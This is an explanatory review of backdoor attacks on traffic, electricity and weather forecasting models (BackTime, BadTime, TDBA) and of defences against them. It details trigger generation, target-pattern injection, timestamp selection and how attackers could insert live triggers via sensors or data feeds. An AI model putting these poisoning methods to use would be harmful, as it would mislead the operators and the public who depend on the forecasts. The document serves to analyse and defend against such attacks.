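# Backdoor attacks that steer multivariate and spatio-temporal forecasts

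## What a backdoor in a forecasting model is

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. It stays dormant until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the model's input. Researchers first studied backdoors at length in image and language models, where a few altered pixels or an added phrase could make a model assign a label the attacker had chosen. A forecasting model outputs a series of future values instead of a label, such as the traffic on a road over the next hour or the load on a power grid over the next month. The attacker wants those values to follow a chosen pattern, such as one that shows a traffic jam that is not going to happen.

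*Mind the Intention* (2026) counts the attack in *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) as the first on forecasting models. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to forecasts hundreds of steps long. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced TDBA (temporally decoupled backdoor attack), in which the attacker also chooses when within the forecast the false shape begins. The attacks share most of their setup but give the attacker different powers, which affects how comparable their results are.

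### Forecasting many series at once

The benchmark dataset PEMS03 holds readings from 358 of the more than 39,000 traffic detectors on California's highways. It covers 91 days at five-minute intervals, or 26,208 time steps. The series from one detector is a *variable*, or channel. Multivariate forecasting means predicting all 358 variables together, so that recent readings from one road can inform the forecast for another. The model reads a stretch of past values, the *input window*, and predicts values for a fixed number of future steps, the *prediction horizon*. Lin and colleagues set both to 12 steps on this dataset, so the model uses one hour of readings to forecast the next hour.

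The dataset is a table $X$ with $T$ rows (time steps) and $N$ columns (variables). At time $t$, the input window is $X[t-t_{IN}:t]$ and the true future is $X[t:t+t_{OUT}]$, where each slice includes its first index and excludes its last. The model $f_\theta$ maps a $t_{IN} \times N$ input to a $t_{OUT} \times N$ forecast. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the forecast error, usually measured as the mean absolute error (MAE, the average absolute difference between forecast and true values) or the mean squared error.

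A sliding window turns one long table into many training examples. The first example pairs steps 1 to 12 as input with steps 13 to 24 as the target, the next pairs steps 2 to 13 with steps 14 to 25, and so on to the end. The full PEMS03 dataset yields 26,185 such pairs. Neighbouring pairs share nearly all their numbers, and a typical reading appears in 24 pairs, 12 times as input and 12 times as part of the target. Altering one reading therefore changes 24 training examples, which complicates matters for both the attacker and the defender.

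Forecasting is *spatio-temporal* when the variables also have locations and links between them. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) describes a road network as a graph whose nodes are sensors or road segments. The links are either set from prior knowledge, such as the distance between two sensors, or learned during the model's training. Much multivariate data has no such graph. For example, ETTm1, another common benchmark, records an electricity transformer's oil temperature and six measures of its load.

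Several families of model do this work:

- Recurrent networks move through the window one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward, a running summary of what came before.
- Graph networks pass information along the links between variables.
- Transformers use attention, a mechanism that weighs each part of the input against the others. In most of them a part is a moment or a stretch of time, but in iTransformer, as *Tailored Architectures for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes, it is the whole history of one variable.
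- MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are plain stacks of fully connected layers with no built-in sense of order.

Convolutional models, which slide small filters over the data, are also common, and all three attack papers test their attacks on one of them, TimesNet. None of the papers includes graph networks in its main experiments, even though BackTime and TDBA use road-sensor data. Their results on "spatio-temporal" series come from models that have to infer any link between roads from the readings alone.

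### The two goals of the attacker

A model has a forecasting backdoor when it does two things. On clean inputs it forecasts about as well as an honestly trained model. On inputs that contain the trigger, its forecast for certain variables, the *target variables*, follows a shape that the attacker fixed in advance, the *target pattern*. Xiang and colleagues write the training objective behind this as a sum of two errors (the notation here is slightly simplified):

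$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\in D_p}\,\ell(f_\theta(x'),y')$$

Here $D_c$ is the set of clean training pairs and $D_p$ the set of poisoned ones. In a poisoned pair, $x'$ is an input containing the trigger, and $y'$ is a future into which the attacker has written the target pattern. The loss $\ell$ is the ordinary forecasting error. A victim who unknowingly trains on a dataset containing both kinds of pair minimises much the same sum.

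In the PEMS03 experiments of Lin and colleagues, the trigger lasts four steps (20 minutes) and the target pattern lasts the next seven (35 minutes). The attacker writes the trigger and then the pattern into the series, so that the model learns to forecast the pattern after the trigger.

Each goal has its own error measure. The *clean error* is the MAE between forecast and truth on inputs without a trigger. The *attack error* is the MAE between the forecast on a triggered input and the attacker's target, so a low value means a strong attack. When FEDformer, a Transformer, was trained on unpoisoned PEMS03 data, its clean error was 15.78, and the MAE between its ordinary forecasts and a cone-shaped target pattern was 39.86. After BackTime's poisoning, the clean error was 16.34 and the attack error 14.05. An operator who checked only the poisoned model's accuracy would have seen an error less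 than 4% higher.

A low attack error does not by itself show that an attack worked. If the target pattern happens to resemble the traffic that would have occurred anyway, the error will be small even when the attack has failed, as Lin and colleagues themselves point out.

The two goals also don't specify what should happen to the variables and time steps the attacker did not target. In TDBA, Liu and colleagues require the forecast to stay accurate for all of them. In *TimeGuard*, a study of defences, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) likewise expect the remaining variables to behave as before. The *side error* measures this as the MAE on the untargeted part of the forecast when the trigger is present. BackTime's stated goals do not include this requirement, and its main results do not report side error. A model that changed the forecasts of all 358 sensors when the attacker wanted to change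 only some of them would still pass BackTime's test.

### Two attacks that look similar

An attacker can also mislead a forecasting model without tampering with its training. In a test-time attack, usually called an adversarial perturbation, the attacker adds small, carefully computed changes to the model's live input and leaves the model itself unchanged. Liu and colleagues did this to traffic models in 2022. By perturbing 10% of the sensors, they raised the average error across the network from 1.975 to 6.1329.

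Backdoors differ from test-time attacks in where the model's weakness comes from. A test-time attack exploits sensitivities left by ordinary training, and finding them generally requires the model's gradients, its answers to queries or a stand-in model. A backdoor exploits a weakness that the attacker put there. Both can steer a forecast as well as spoil it. *Fre-CW* (2025) describes a test-time attack that pushes the forecast towards a predetermined sequence, and *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) covers test-time attacks that spoil forecasts and ones that steer them. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) observes that existing test-time attacks compute a new perturbation for every input window, although consecutive windows share most of their readings. BadTime's backdoor trigger is a fixed set of values once training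 ends, while BackTime uses a small generator network to compute each trigger from the readings just before it.

A direct way to tell a backdoor from an adversarial perturbation is to feed the triggered input to a model trained on clean data. If that model's forecast also shifts, the trigger is acting at least partly as an adversarial perturbation. Lin and colleagues ran this control in a preliminary experiment on which timestamps to poison. In their main results, however, they gave the clean model only clean inputs, as did Xiang and colleagues. It seems unlikely that a clean model would forecast the attacker's cone-shaped pattern without being trained to, but the published averages do not show how much of the shift comes from the planted association.

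Poisoning that only degrades accuracy is easier to distinguish from a backdoor, because it makes the model forecast badly in general and so raises the clean error. Nguyen and colleagues use the two errors to classify outcomes: a low clean error is normal behaviour, a low attack error is success for the attacker, and a high clean error is general failure. The victim of degrading poison can notice the damage on any trustworthy test set and discard the model, whereas a backdoored model passes the same test and is deployed.

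### What the attacker controls during training

In the literature, the attacker has one of two positions. In the first, the attacker supplies or alters the training data and the victim trains the model. For TDBA, Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the training set but does not know the victim's architecture, optimisation algorithm or settings. They have in mind organisations that train private models on public or purchased datasets. Lin and colleagues assume the same access to the data. They do not explicitly say that the attacker doesn't know the victim's model, but their method fits that assumption, because the attacker designs the triggers on a *surrogate model*, the attacker's own forecaster used in place of the victim's.

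Both teams made their triggers with FEDformer as the surrogate and then attacked TimesNet, Autoformer and FEDformer itself, so their results show how well a trigger made for one model works on another. In a third of the cases, the attacker had in effect guessed the architecture. BackTime's attack error on PEMS03 was lowest on FEDformer, at 14.05, against 17.68 on Autoformer and 20.83 on TimesNet. Random triggers, which need no surrogate, produced the same order (15.70, 20.98 and 29.30), so FEDformer's low error is probably not due to the matching surrogate. FEDformer seems simply to be easier to poison. BackTime improved most over random triggers on TimesNet, the model least like its surrogate, which is decent evidence that the triggers carry over, though only across three architectures, two of them closely related Transformers.

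BadTime assumes a stronger attacker. Xiang and colleagues suppose that the victim hands its data, chosen architecture and training configuration to an outside training platform that the attacker runs. The attacker can poison the data and change the training procedure, but can't change the architecture, because the victim can inspect it. The attacker doesn't need a surrogate model, because it can tune the trigger on the real model during training. It can also give the few poisoned examples extra weight in training.

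That extra weight makes the attack more accurate. On ETTh1, an hourly relative of ETTm1, with TimesNet as the victim model, BadTime had an attack error of 0.312, compared with 0.750 for BackTime (these errors are on a different scale from the traffic figures). When Xiang and colleagues replaced their custom training objective with the standard sum shown above, BadTime's error rose to 0.561, which erased more than half of its lead. This somewhat overstates the benefit of controlling training, because the swap also removed some terms that shape the trigger, which an attacker who only supplies data could have kept. Still, the headline result, that BadTime cuts BackTime's attack error by 57% on average, compares an attacker who runs the training with a method built for one who does not.

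A victim that trains on someone else's data controls the training but cannot be sure that any given example is clean. If it outsources the training instead, it still has its own clean data and has reason to distrust only the finished model.

### What the attacker needs afterwards

After planting the backdoor, the attacker must insert the trigger into the deployed model's live input in time to affect the targeted forecast. Xiang and colleagues list tampering with sensors or smart meters, falsifying readings in transit, and compromising an upstream data feed as ways to do this. They assume the attacker has no other access to the deployed system. For TDBA, Liu and colleagues suggest that someone could even produce a trigger physically, by controlling the traffic at an intersection.

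The triggers that the papers call small may be small in amplitude, but some require extensive access to the data source. BackTime poisons 30% of the variables by default. On PEMS03, about 107 sensors must report false values for the same 20 minutes, for a total of about 430 readings. BadTime needs only two variables and 28 values, even on a dataset of 321 electricity customers. On hourly data, though, each of its two fragments lasts 14 hours, and the attacker must control the meter for that long.

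An attacker with that kind of access could also try perturbing the inputs at test time, without tampering with training. A backdoor should have the advantage of reliably producing the forecast shape the attacker chose, with no need to probe the deployed model. None of the three attack papers measures this advantage in its main experiments. Those experiments compare the attacks with clean training, simpler ways of making a trigger, and BackTime, but not with a test-time attack on the same sensors.

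## How forecasting differs from classification as a target

To plant a backdoor in a classifier, the attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and changes their labels to the class the attacker wants. Lin and colleagues list four ways forecasting differs. The target is a sequence instead of a label, the attacker must compute the trigger before the future is known, the target pattern itself ends up in the training data, and many training windows contain only fragments of the injected material. They also list two properties of the data: people can't easily read a raw time series, and its variables depend on one another. But by their own comparison, both also apply to attacks on time-series classifiers.

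Some of the four differences belong to forecasting itself. Others depend on the attacker's position, and would disappear if the attacker ran the training.

### A sequence instead of a label

A target pattern replaces only part of a forecast, whereas relabelling an image replaces everything the model learns from that example. With BackTime's settings on PEMS03, a forecast has 4,296 numbers (12 steps for 358 sensors), and the attacker wants to control about 749 of them (seven steps for about 107 sensors). Even in a training window with the complete trigger and pattern, only 17% of the values the model learns to predict are false. With BadTime's default settings, the share is about 5%, because the attacker targets a tenth of the variables and 52 of 96 steps.

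Xiang and colleagues argue that this averaging dilutes the attacker's signal, which is why BadTime weights the false part of the forecast separately in training. This dilution is not on BackTime's list, but it results directly from predicting many numbers at once.

The attacker's target can also depend on current conditions. In BackTime, the target pattern is a fixed shape added to the last reading before the trigger, so the false forecast starts from 200 if a sensor counted 200 vehicles at that point and from 20 if it counted 20. In BadTime, and in TDBA's published equation, the target pattern is instead a set of absolute values.

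### A trigger computed from the past

An attacker who falsifies a traffic reading has to choose the false value before the true one reaches the forecasting system. Lin and colleagues conclude that a trigger can depend only on earlier data. BackTime's generator is stricter than necessary because it computes all four trigger values from readings that precede the first. On PEMS03, the attacker has the whole trigger about 20 minutes before the forecast it is meant to change.

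This restriction applies only when the attacker uses the backdoor. While poisoning the training data, the attacker has the full history, and BackTime uses it to choose timestamps where a model's forecasts turned out to be wrong. The restriction also does not affect a fixed trigger such as BadTime's, which needs no recent data. It comes from working with live data rather than from forecasting itself, so it would also apply to a classifier that monitors a live sensor feed.

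One of TDBA's two trigger generators takes a future containing the target pattern and produces the trigger that should come before it. As Liu and colleagues define it, this generator needs the full 12-step future as input. The pattern fills seven of those steps on each targeted variable, and the other five hold real readings. A researcher can take those readings from stored data, but an attacker on a live feed would have to substitute something else, such as forecasts, because the readings don't exist yet. The trigger might then work less well.

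### A target pattern inside the training data

An image and its label are separate objects, so an attacker can change one without changing the other. In a time series, the target values for one training window are also input values for later windows. An attacker who edits the series before training can therefore set a false target only by writing false readings into the data, where the victim might notice them.

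Lin and colleagues therefore limit the size of both the trigger $g$ and the target pattern $p$:

$$\|g\|_\infty \le \Delta_{TGR}, \qquad \|p\|_\infty \le \Delta_{PTN}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value in the sequence, and each $\Delta$ is a budget. Ideally the false readings would stay close to what would have happened without the attack, but the attacker can't know that when inserting a live trigger, so the budgets keep them close to recent history instead.

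The budget for the pattern is a weaker safeguard than the one for the trigger. BackTime's optimisation adjusts the trigger within its budget but never changes the pattern, so the attacker has to pick a pattern that already fits. A limit on height also doesn't prevent sudden changes at the pattern's edges. Real readings resume straight after the seventh step, so a pattern that ends higher than it began can be followed by a sudden drop. The attacker also faces a trade-off that a classifier's attacker does not, because a larger false traffic jam would probably change more decisions, but it also leaves larger false readings in the training set.

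BadTime avoids the problem because its attacker runs the training and can replace the future values in each chosen window at that stage, without writing the pattern into a series that the victim will inspect. This makes poisoning a forecast much like relabelling an image. BadTime's penalties for abrupt changes and values outside the normal range apply only to the trigger.

### Fragments in overlapping windows

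Suppose the attacker uses BackTime's settings to poison only one timestamp, $t$. The trigger fills the four steps before $t$, and the pattern fills the seven steps from $t$ onwards, which makes 11 false steps in a row. Each training window covers 24 steps, half input and half future, so 34 windows contain at least one false step. Most of these windows contain only some of the 11.

Lin and colleagues handle this with *soft identification*, a weight that expresses how far a window counts as poisoned. For a window whose forecast starts at step $s$, the weight is

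$$\beta(s) = \eta\!\left(\frac{c^{PTN}_s}{t_{PTN}}\right)\cdot \mathbb{1}\!\left(c^{TGR}_s = t_{TGR}\right)$$

where $c^{TGR}_s$ is the number of trigger steps in the input, $c^{PTN}_s$ is the number of pattern steps in the future, and $t_{TGR}$ and $t_{PTN}$ are the full lengths, here 4 and 7. The last factor is 1 if the input holds the entire trigger and 0 otherwise. The function $\eta$ turns the visible share of the pattern into a weight, and in the experiments it is simply $\eta(x)=x$. The 34 windows then divide as follows.

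| Forecast starts at | Windows | False steps in the input | False steps in the future | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t-15$ to $t-4$ | 12 | None | Some or all of the trigger and pattern | 0 |
| $t-3$ to $t-1$ | 3 | First one to three trigger steps | Rest of the trigger, whole pattern | 0 |
| $t$ | 1 | Whole trigger | Whole pattern | 1 |
| $t+1$ to $t+6$ | 6 | Whole trigger, start of the pattern | Rest of the pattern | 6/7 down to 1/7 |
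| $t+7$ and $t+8$ | 2 | Whole trigger, whole pattern | None | 0 |
| $t+9$ to $t+18$ | 10 | Whatever has not yet left the window | None | 0 |

Nine windows contain the whole trigger, and seven of those have a positive weight. The seven weights add up to 4, so the 34 affected windows have the same total weight in the attacker's objective as four fully poisoned ones.

Lin and colleagues describe $\eta$ as "monotonically decreasing" but also require $\eta(0)=0$ and $\eta(1)=1$, which no decreasing function can satisfy. The final conference version keeps this wording. Liu and colleagues, who reuse the function in TDBA, correctly describe it as a weight that grows with the visible share of the pattern. The original wording may refer to time, since the weight falls as the window moves forward and less of the pattern lies in the future. TDBA also multiplies the weight by a factor that shrinks when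 the pattern starts later in the forecast.

Soft identification gives a weight of 0 to any window with an incomplete trigger, even one with three of the four trigger steps and the complete pattern. The assumption is that an incomplete trigger does not activate the backdoor. Lin and colleagues note elsewhere that missing values might disable a trigger, but they don't present this as a measured result.

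Also, only the attacker uses the weights, to tune the trigger. The victim doesn't know them and trains on all 34 windows equally. The three windows with part of the trigger before the pattern could teach the model to respond to partial triggers. The 12 windows with clean inputs work against the attacker, because at least some of them show the pattern arriving without a trigger. Poisoning an image doesn't affect other examples in this way. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the overlap also helps explain why a defender can't pick out poisoned windows by their training loss.

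Only the window starting exactly at $t$ resembles a real attack. In the next six windows, the first steps of the false pattern follow the trigger. On a live feed, real readings would follow the trigger unless the attacker kept falsifying them. So when the system updates its forecast five minutes later, the model receives an input that its training data did not directly prepare it for, and the false forecast may not last.

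### What a 3% poisoning rate means

BackTime's default temporal injection rate of 3% understates how much data is altered, because it counts only the timestamps the attacker selects, and the attack falsifies 11 steps for each one. The training part of PEMS03 has about 15,725 steps, so 3% is about 472 timestamps and up to 5,192 false steps, or a third of the training series on each targeted sensor. Because the attacker targets 30% of the sensors, up to about 10% of all training readings are false.

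At most a third of the steps on the targeted sensors are false, and the share is lower if neighbouring injections overlap. It would be about 28% if the attacker drew the timestamps at random, and just over 3% if all 472 timestamps formed one unbroken run. BackTime's share is probably between these two. It selects the timestamps with the highest forecast error, which are likely to cluster because neighbouring windows share nearly all their readings, and the published algorithm sets no minimum distance between them.

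The share of affected training windows can be higher still. If the injections were evenly spaced, one would occur about every 33 steps and touch 34 windows, so practically every window would contain a false reading. With random injections, the share would be nearly two thirds. The 3% figure correctly describes the windows in which the whole trigger comes immediately before the whole pattern, but it is a poor measure of how much clean data a defender has left. Lin and colleagues found that the attack still worked at a rate of 1.5%, which by the same arithmetic means false values in up to 16.5% of the steps on targeted sensors.

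BadTime's default rate of 10% is instead the share of training windows that the attacker alters. The attacker alters each window separately, so the change does not carry over to neighbouring windows that share the same readings. BadTime thus has more than three times as many fully poisoned windows as BackTime but may affect far fewer windows overall, so comparing the two percentages directly would be misleading.

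### Why there is no natural success rate

Researchers usually measure a backdoor in a classifier by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Forecasts have no equivalent line between success and failure. If the attacker wants a forecast of 260 vehicles and the model predicts 245, whether the attack worked depends on what someone does with the forecast. A threshold could come from that decision, such as the flow at which a traffic signal changes its timing, but it would differ between applications.

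Lin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues instead report average errors, which can hide how often an attack succeeds. An attack error of 20 could mean that every forecast is moderately close to the pattern, or that most are very close and a few are far off. Lin and colleagues also report the root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses. For BackTime on PEMS03 with TimesNet, it is 30.94, against a mean absolute error of 20.83. The gap means that the misses vary in size, but it does not show whether the large ones belong to particular sensors, steps or occasions.

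### The three errors and what to compare them with

Liu and colleagues define the three errors most precisely. Let $x$ be a clean input, $x'$ the same input with a trigger, $y$ the true future, and $y'$ the future with the target pattern written in. Let $A$ be the set of positions in the forecast (a position is one step of one variable) where the pattern belongs, and $B$ all the other positions. Then

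$$\text{clean error} = \operatorname{mean}\,|f(x)-y|$$
$$\text{attack error} = \operatorname{mean}_{A}\,|f(x')-y'|$$
$$\text{side error} = \operatorname{mean}_{B}\,|f(x')-y'|$$

with the averages taken over the test data as well. In $B$, $y'$ is simply the true future (as long as no other injection is nearby).

A target pattern can happen to resemble ordinary traffic, so an attack's error has to be compared with a clean model's error on the same pattern. When Lin and colleagues trained TimesNet on clean PEMS03 data, its forecasts had an error of 28.63 against the cone-shaped pattern. An attack with random triggers had an error of 29.30, so it brought the forecasts no closer to the pattern. Manhattan, a simple baseline that takes its triggers from the readings that preceded naturally similar patterns, reached 26.33, an improvement of only 8%. BackTime's error on PEMS04, another traffic dataset,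 was close to that, at 25.66, but it was about half the clean model's error of 51.43.

For this reason, Lin and colleagues also report their results as percentage reductions from the clean model. BackTime's average reduction is 50.8% on PEMS03 and 44.1% on PEMS04. For PEMS08, they report 52.64% in the text, but the averages in their results table imply 47%. The reduction depends heavily on the clean model's distance from the pattern, which varies between models. On PEMS08, this distance was 27.83 for FEDformer and 55.66 for TimesNet, although the two forecast real traffic with similar accuracy.

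The attack error can also be compared with the clean error of the same poisoned model. Averaged over three models on PEMS03, BackTime's attack error was 17.52 and its clean error 18.23, so the poisoned models predicted the false pattern about as accurately as real traffic. On the Weather dataset, the attack error was 15.49 and the clean error 8.43. The models predicted the false pattern much less accurately than the real weather, even though their attack error was over 80% lower than the clean model's.

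On Weather, the average clean error fell from 12.75 with clean training to 8.43 after BackTime's poisoning, and TimesNet's fell by more than half. False data is unlikely to improve a model that much, so something else probably differed between the runs, or the results vary a lot from one run to the next. Lin and colleagues ran each experiment three times but give only the mean, so a reader can't tell whether a difference of a few per cent in clean error comes from the attack or from noise.

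Xiang and colleagues train BadTime with a separate loss, close to side error, for the non-target variables of poisoned windows. When Liu and colleagues re-ran BackTime on PEMS03, its side error was 18.49 and its clean error 17.53, so the disturbance was small on average. But an average over thousands of positions could hide a large error on a few roads.

Side error also needs to be compared with the same model's error on the same positions without the trigger. In the same experiments, random triggers gave a side error of 15.69 and a clean error of 18.10. A random trigger is unlikely to improve the rest of the forecast, so the two averages probably cover positions of unequal difficulty.

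Defenders want the attack error to go up, which creates a further problem. Nguyen and colleagues found "false wins", where a defence raised the attack error mainly by making the model worse at forecasting in general. To penalise this, they combine relative changes in the two errors into a score called FDER (forecasting defense effectiveness rating):

$$\text{FDER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{P_0}{P}\right)-\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{C_0}{C}\right)+1\right]$$

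Here $P_0$ and $C_0$ are the attack and clean errors of the undefended model, and $P$ and $C$ are the errors after the defence. A score of 0.5 means no net benefit. If a defence doubles the attack error and leaves the clean error unchanged, it scores 0.75. But the score keeps rising with the attack error, even after the forecasts are as far from the pattern as a clean model's. A defence that makes forecasts erratic only when the trigger is present could therefore outscore one that restores normal behaviour.

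None of the raw errors are comparable across datasets, because they depend on the units and on how much the series varies. BackTime's average attack error is 17.52 on PEMS03 and 1.41 on ETTm1, a twelvefold difference, yet the reductions from the clean model are similar, at 51% and 45%. Results for one attack on one dataset also differ between papers:

| Study | BackTime's attack error on PEMS03 | Models averaged | Start of the target pattern |
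|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 17.52 | TimesNet, FEDformer, Autoformer | Right after the trigger |
| Liu and colleagues | 22.04 | TimesNet, FEDformer, Autoformer | Various delays after the trigger |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 14.20 | TimesNet, FEDformer, SimpleTM | Right after the trigger |

Nguyen and colleagues replaced one of the three models. Liu and colleagues kept all three but trained a separate version of BackTime for each possible delay and averaged the results. They also chose the attacked variables separately for each injection. The change raised the attack error from 20.83 in the original paper to 27.82 on TimesNet, but only from 17.68 to 18.28 on Autoformer. Their main results do not include a model trained on clean data, so a reader can't tell how much of the increase comes from a less effective attack and how much from a target that was already further from the ordinary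 forecast.

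## How BackTime poisons a series and generates its trigger

BackTime's attacker can influence the victim's model only through false readings in its training data. Lin and colleagues let the attacker freely choose the target variables, which also carry the trigger. BackTime's algorithm determines when the false stretches occur and what values each trigger takes.

### What the attacker writes into the series

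At each chosen timestamp $t$, the attacker overwrites 11 readings on every target variable:

$$X[t-t_{TGR}:t,\;S] \;\leftarrow\; X[t-t_{TGR}-1,\;S]\oplus g$$
$$X[t:t+t_{PTN},\;S] \;\leftarrow\; X[t-t_{TGR}-1,\;S]\oplus p$$

Here $S$ is the set of target variables, $g$ is the trigger and $p$ is the target pattern. In both lines, $\oplus$ adds the last genuine reading before the trigger to every step of $g$ or $p$. Lin and colleagues' preprint mistakenly has $g$ in the second line too, where a four-step trigger would have to fill a seven-step gap. The conference version and the restatement by Nguyen and colleagues both have $p$ there.

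The budgets in the experiments are 0.2 standard deviations for the trigger and 0.4 for the pattern. Suppose a sensor counted 200 vehicles just before the trigger, and the standard deviation is 100. The four trigger readings then lie between 180 and 220, and the seven pattern readings between 160 and 240, so a false traffic jam would be fairly modest.

The attacker replaces the true readings instead of adding a small disturbance to them. If traffic was climbing from 200 to 280 vehicles during those 20 minutes, the false readings would stay nearly level. The budget does not limit the resulting gap, because it limits the distance from the last genuine reading, not from the true values.

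### Choosing the timestamps

Lin and colleagues first tested whether some timestamps are easier to poison than others. They trained a model on clean PEMS03 data and sorted the timestamps into ten equal groups, from lowest forecast error to highest. They then ran a deliberately weak attack on each group. They wrote the same fixed trigger (−0.05, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05) and a cone-shaped pattern into all 358 variables at every timestamp in the group, then trained a new model on the poisoned data.

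BackTime scored each group of timestamps by measuring the attacked model's error against the target pattern and subtracting the clean model's error on the same triggered inputs. The subtraction corrects for times when the pattern happened to resemble real traffic. The score was lower for groups that were harder to forecast, so the attack changed forecasts most where the clean model was least accurate. BackTime therefore poisons the timestamps with the highest forecast error.

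Lin and colleagues do not explain the trend. A theorem that Nguyen and colleagues derived while designing a defence offers a possible reason. They approximate the forecaster by a kernel regressor, which averages the futures of its training windows and gives more weight to windows whose inputs resemble the current one. For a triggered input $x$, whose target is $T(x)$, the forecast $\hat y(x)$ satisfies

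$$\|\hat y(x)-T(x)\| \;\le\; \frac{N_{bg}\,M\,\varepsilon}{N_p\,e^{-\gamma\sigma_p^2}} \;+\; L_T\,\sigma_p$$

There are $N_p$ poisoned training windows and $N_{bg}$ other windows. $\varepsilon$ is the highest similarity between the triggered input and any of the other windows, and $\sigma_p$ is the typical distance between the triggered input and the poisoned windows. $M$ limits how far the other windows' futures lie from the target, $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and $L_T$ limits how quickly the target changes with the input. The bound is tight when few of the other windows resemble the triggered input and the poisoned windows resemble it closely.

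An unusual moment, such as the half hour after a crash, has few similar windows in the training data, and a clean model would probably forecast it badly. The theorem fits the ten-group result for moments like that. But a model can also forecast badly when something unexpected follows an ordinary history. Such a window has many similar ones in the training data, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to be easy to poison. The theorem also points to a drawback of poisoning mostly unusual moments, because if the attacker then uses the trigger in an ordinary rush hour, the live input will be less like the poisoned ones.

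The trend might also be partly an effect of the scoring. Where a clean model forecasts badly, its forecasts may also be further from the attacker's pattern, which leaves more error for an attack to remove. Because the score is a difference between two errors, it would then be larger for those groups even if the attack removed the same proportion of error everywhere. Lin and colleagues scored each model at the timestamps they had poisoned, so the test shows which injections a model learns, but not whether a trigger learned at one time works at another.

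In the full algorithm, the attacker ranks timestamps by the surrogate's average error over all variables, including those outside the target set. A timestamp can therefore be selected for poisoning because other sensors on the road network are hard to forecast, even if the target sensors are easy to forecast.

### A graph of similar variables

BackTime computes the triggers for all target variables together. Lin and colleagues reason that a trigger that works on one variable will probably work on similar ones, so the generator takes the similarity between variables from a weighted graph whose nodes are the target variables.

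The attacker first applies a discrete Fourier transform to each variable's whole series, which turns it into a sum of waves from slow to fast. Lin and colleagues keep only the 200 slowest. The training part of PEMS03 covers about 55 days, so the fastest wave kept for that dataset repeats roughly every six and a half hours. The remaining waves capture a road's daily and weekly patterns, but nothing as brief as a 20-minute trigger.

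A small two-layer MLP then converts each variable's retained waves, $z_i$, into a list of features. The weight of the link between two variables is the cosine similarity of their features:

$$A_{ij}=\cos\big(\mathrm{MLP}(z_i),\,\mathrm{MLP}(z_j)\big)$$

This equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Two roads at opposite ends of the network can have a strong link if their traffic follows a similar pattern, so the attacker doesn't need a road map. Lin and colleagues keep the graph the same at every timestamp because the attacker wants the backdoor to work at any moment, not just in conditions like those at one point in the training data.

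How much the graph can contribute depends on the number of target variables. At a 30% injection rate, the graph has over 100 nodes on PEMS03 but only two or three on ETTm1, which has seven variables, so there is very little structure to learn on ETTm1.

### From recent readings to a trigger

The generator itself is a graph convolutional network (GCN), a network that combines each node's data with that of its neighbours. Its input is the six readings before the trigger on every target variable, or half an hour of traffic. Liu and colleagues, who adapted the generator for TDBA, write it in a simplified one-layer form:

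$$\hat g = A\,X_{bef}^{\top}\,W$$

$X_{bef}$ holds the six readings for each target variable. The learned matrix $W$ turns these into four trigger values, and $A$ blends those values across similar variables, so two roads with similar periodic patterns and recent traffic receive similar triggers. BackTime's own generator has two layers with 64 hidden units but works the same way.

When Lin and colleagues trained this network, it kept increasing the size of the trigger. They suggest that forecasting models learn large deviations more easily. An added penalty on size took a lot of tuning, so they built the limit into the generator:

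$$g=\Delta_{TGR}\cdot\tanh(\hat g)$$

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the trigger cannot exceed its budget. Training still pushes $\hat g$ towards large values, however, and tanh turns these into trigger values just inside the limit, where the function is almost flat and further training has little effect. For TDBA, Liu and colleagues replaced tanh with softsign, which levels off more gradually, to get smoother triggers.

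### Training the generator and the surrogate in turn

A trigger is useful if a model trained on the poisoned data responds to it. This makes it hard to optimise, because every change to the trigger changes the training data, and therefore the model. Lin and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[\beta(t)\,L_{ATK}(f_{\theta^*}(X'_{t,h}),\,X'_{t,f})\big]$$
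$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[L_{CLN}(f_\theta(X'_{t,h}),\,X'_{t,f})\big]$$

Here $X'$ is the poisoned series, $X'_{t,h}$ and $X'_{t,f}$ are the input and future of the window at $t$, and $\beta$ is the soft-identification weight. The lower line is the victim's ordinary training on every window. The upper line is the search for the trigger that brings the trained model's forecasts closest to the target pattern. Solving this exactly would require training a forecaster to completion for each candidate trigger.

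BackTime approximates the solution by training the surrogate and the generator in turn:

1. During a warm-up, the attacker trains only the surrogate, on clean data. Lin and colleagues found that the generator's performance fluctuated if the surrogate started from random parameters. The forecast errors of the warmed-up surrogate also determine which timestamps to poison.
2. The attacker writes the current triggers into the series and trains the surrogate on all windows, keeping the generator fixed.
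3. The attacker then keeps the surrogate fixed and adjusts the generator to bring the surrogate's forecasts closer to the target pattern.

The attacker repeats the last two steps in every epoch (one round of training), then generates the triggers a final time and releases the poisoned series. The attacker no longer needs the surrogate but keeps the generator to compute triggers from live readings.

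The third step leaves out part of the original problem. Because the surrogate is fixed, the attacker learns how a different trigger would change the current surrogate's forecast, but not how it would change what a new model learns from the data. Attackers compute test-time perturbations the same way, by adjusting an input until a fixed model forecasts a chosen shape. BackTime's triggers may therefore work partly because ordinary training leaves any forecaster sensitive to such inputs, and the main experiments do not rule this out.

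The generator's loss is $l_{atk}+\lambda\,l_{norm}$. The first term is the squared forecast error against the poisoned future, weighted by how much of the pattern is still ahead. The second, which Lin and colleagues call the normalisation loss, affects the trigger's shape:

$$l_{norm}=\operatorname{mean}_{i\in S}\Big|\sum_{k=1}^{t_{TGR}} g[k,i]\Big|$$

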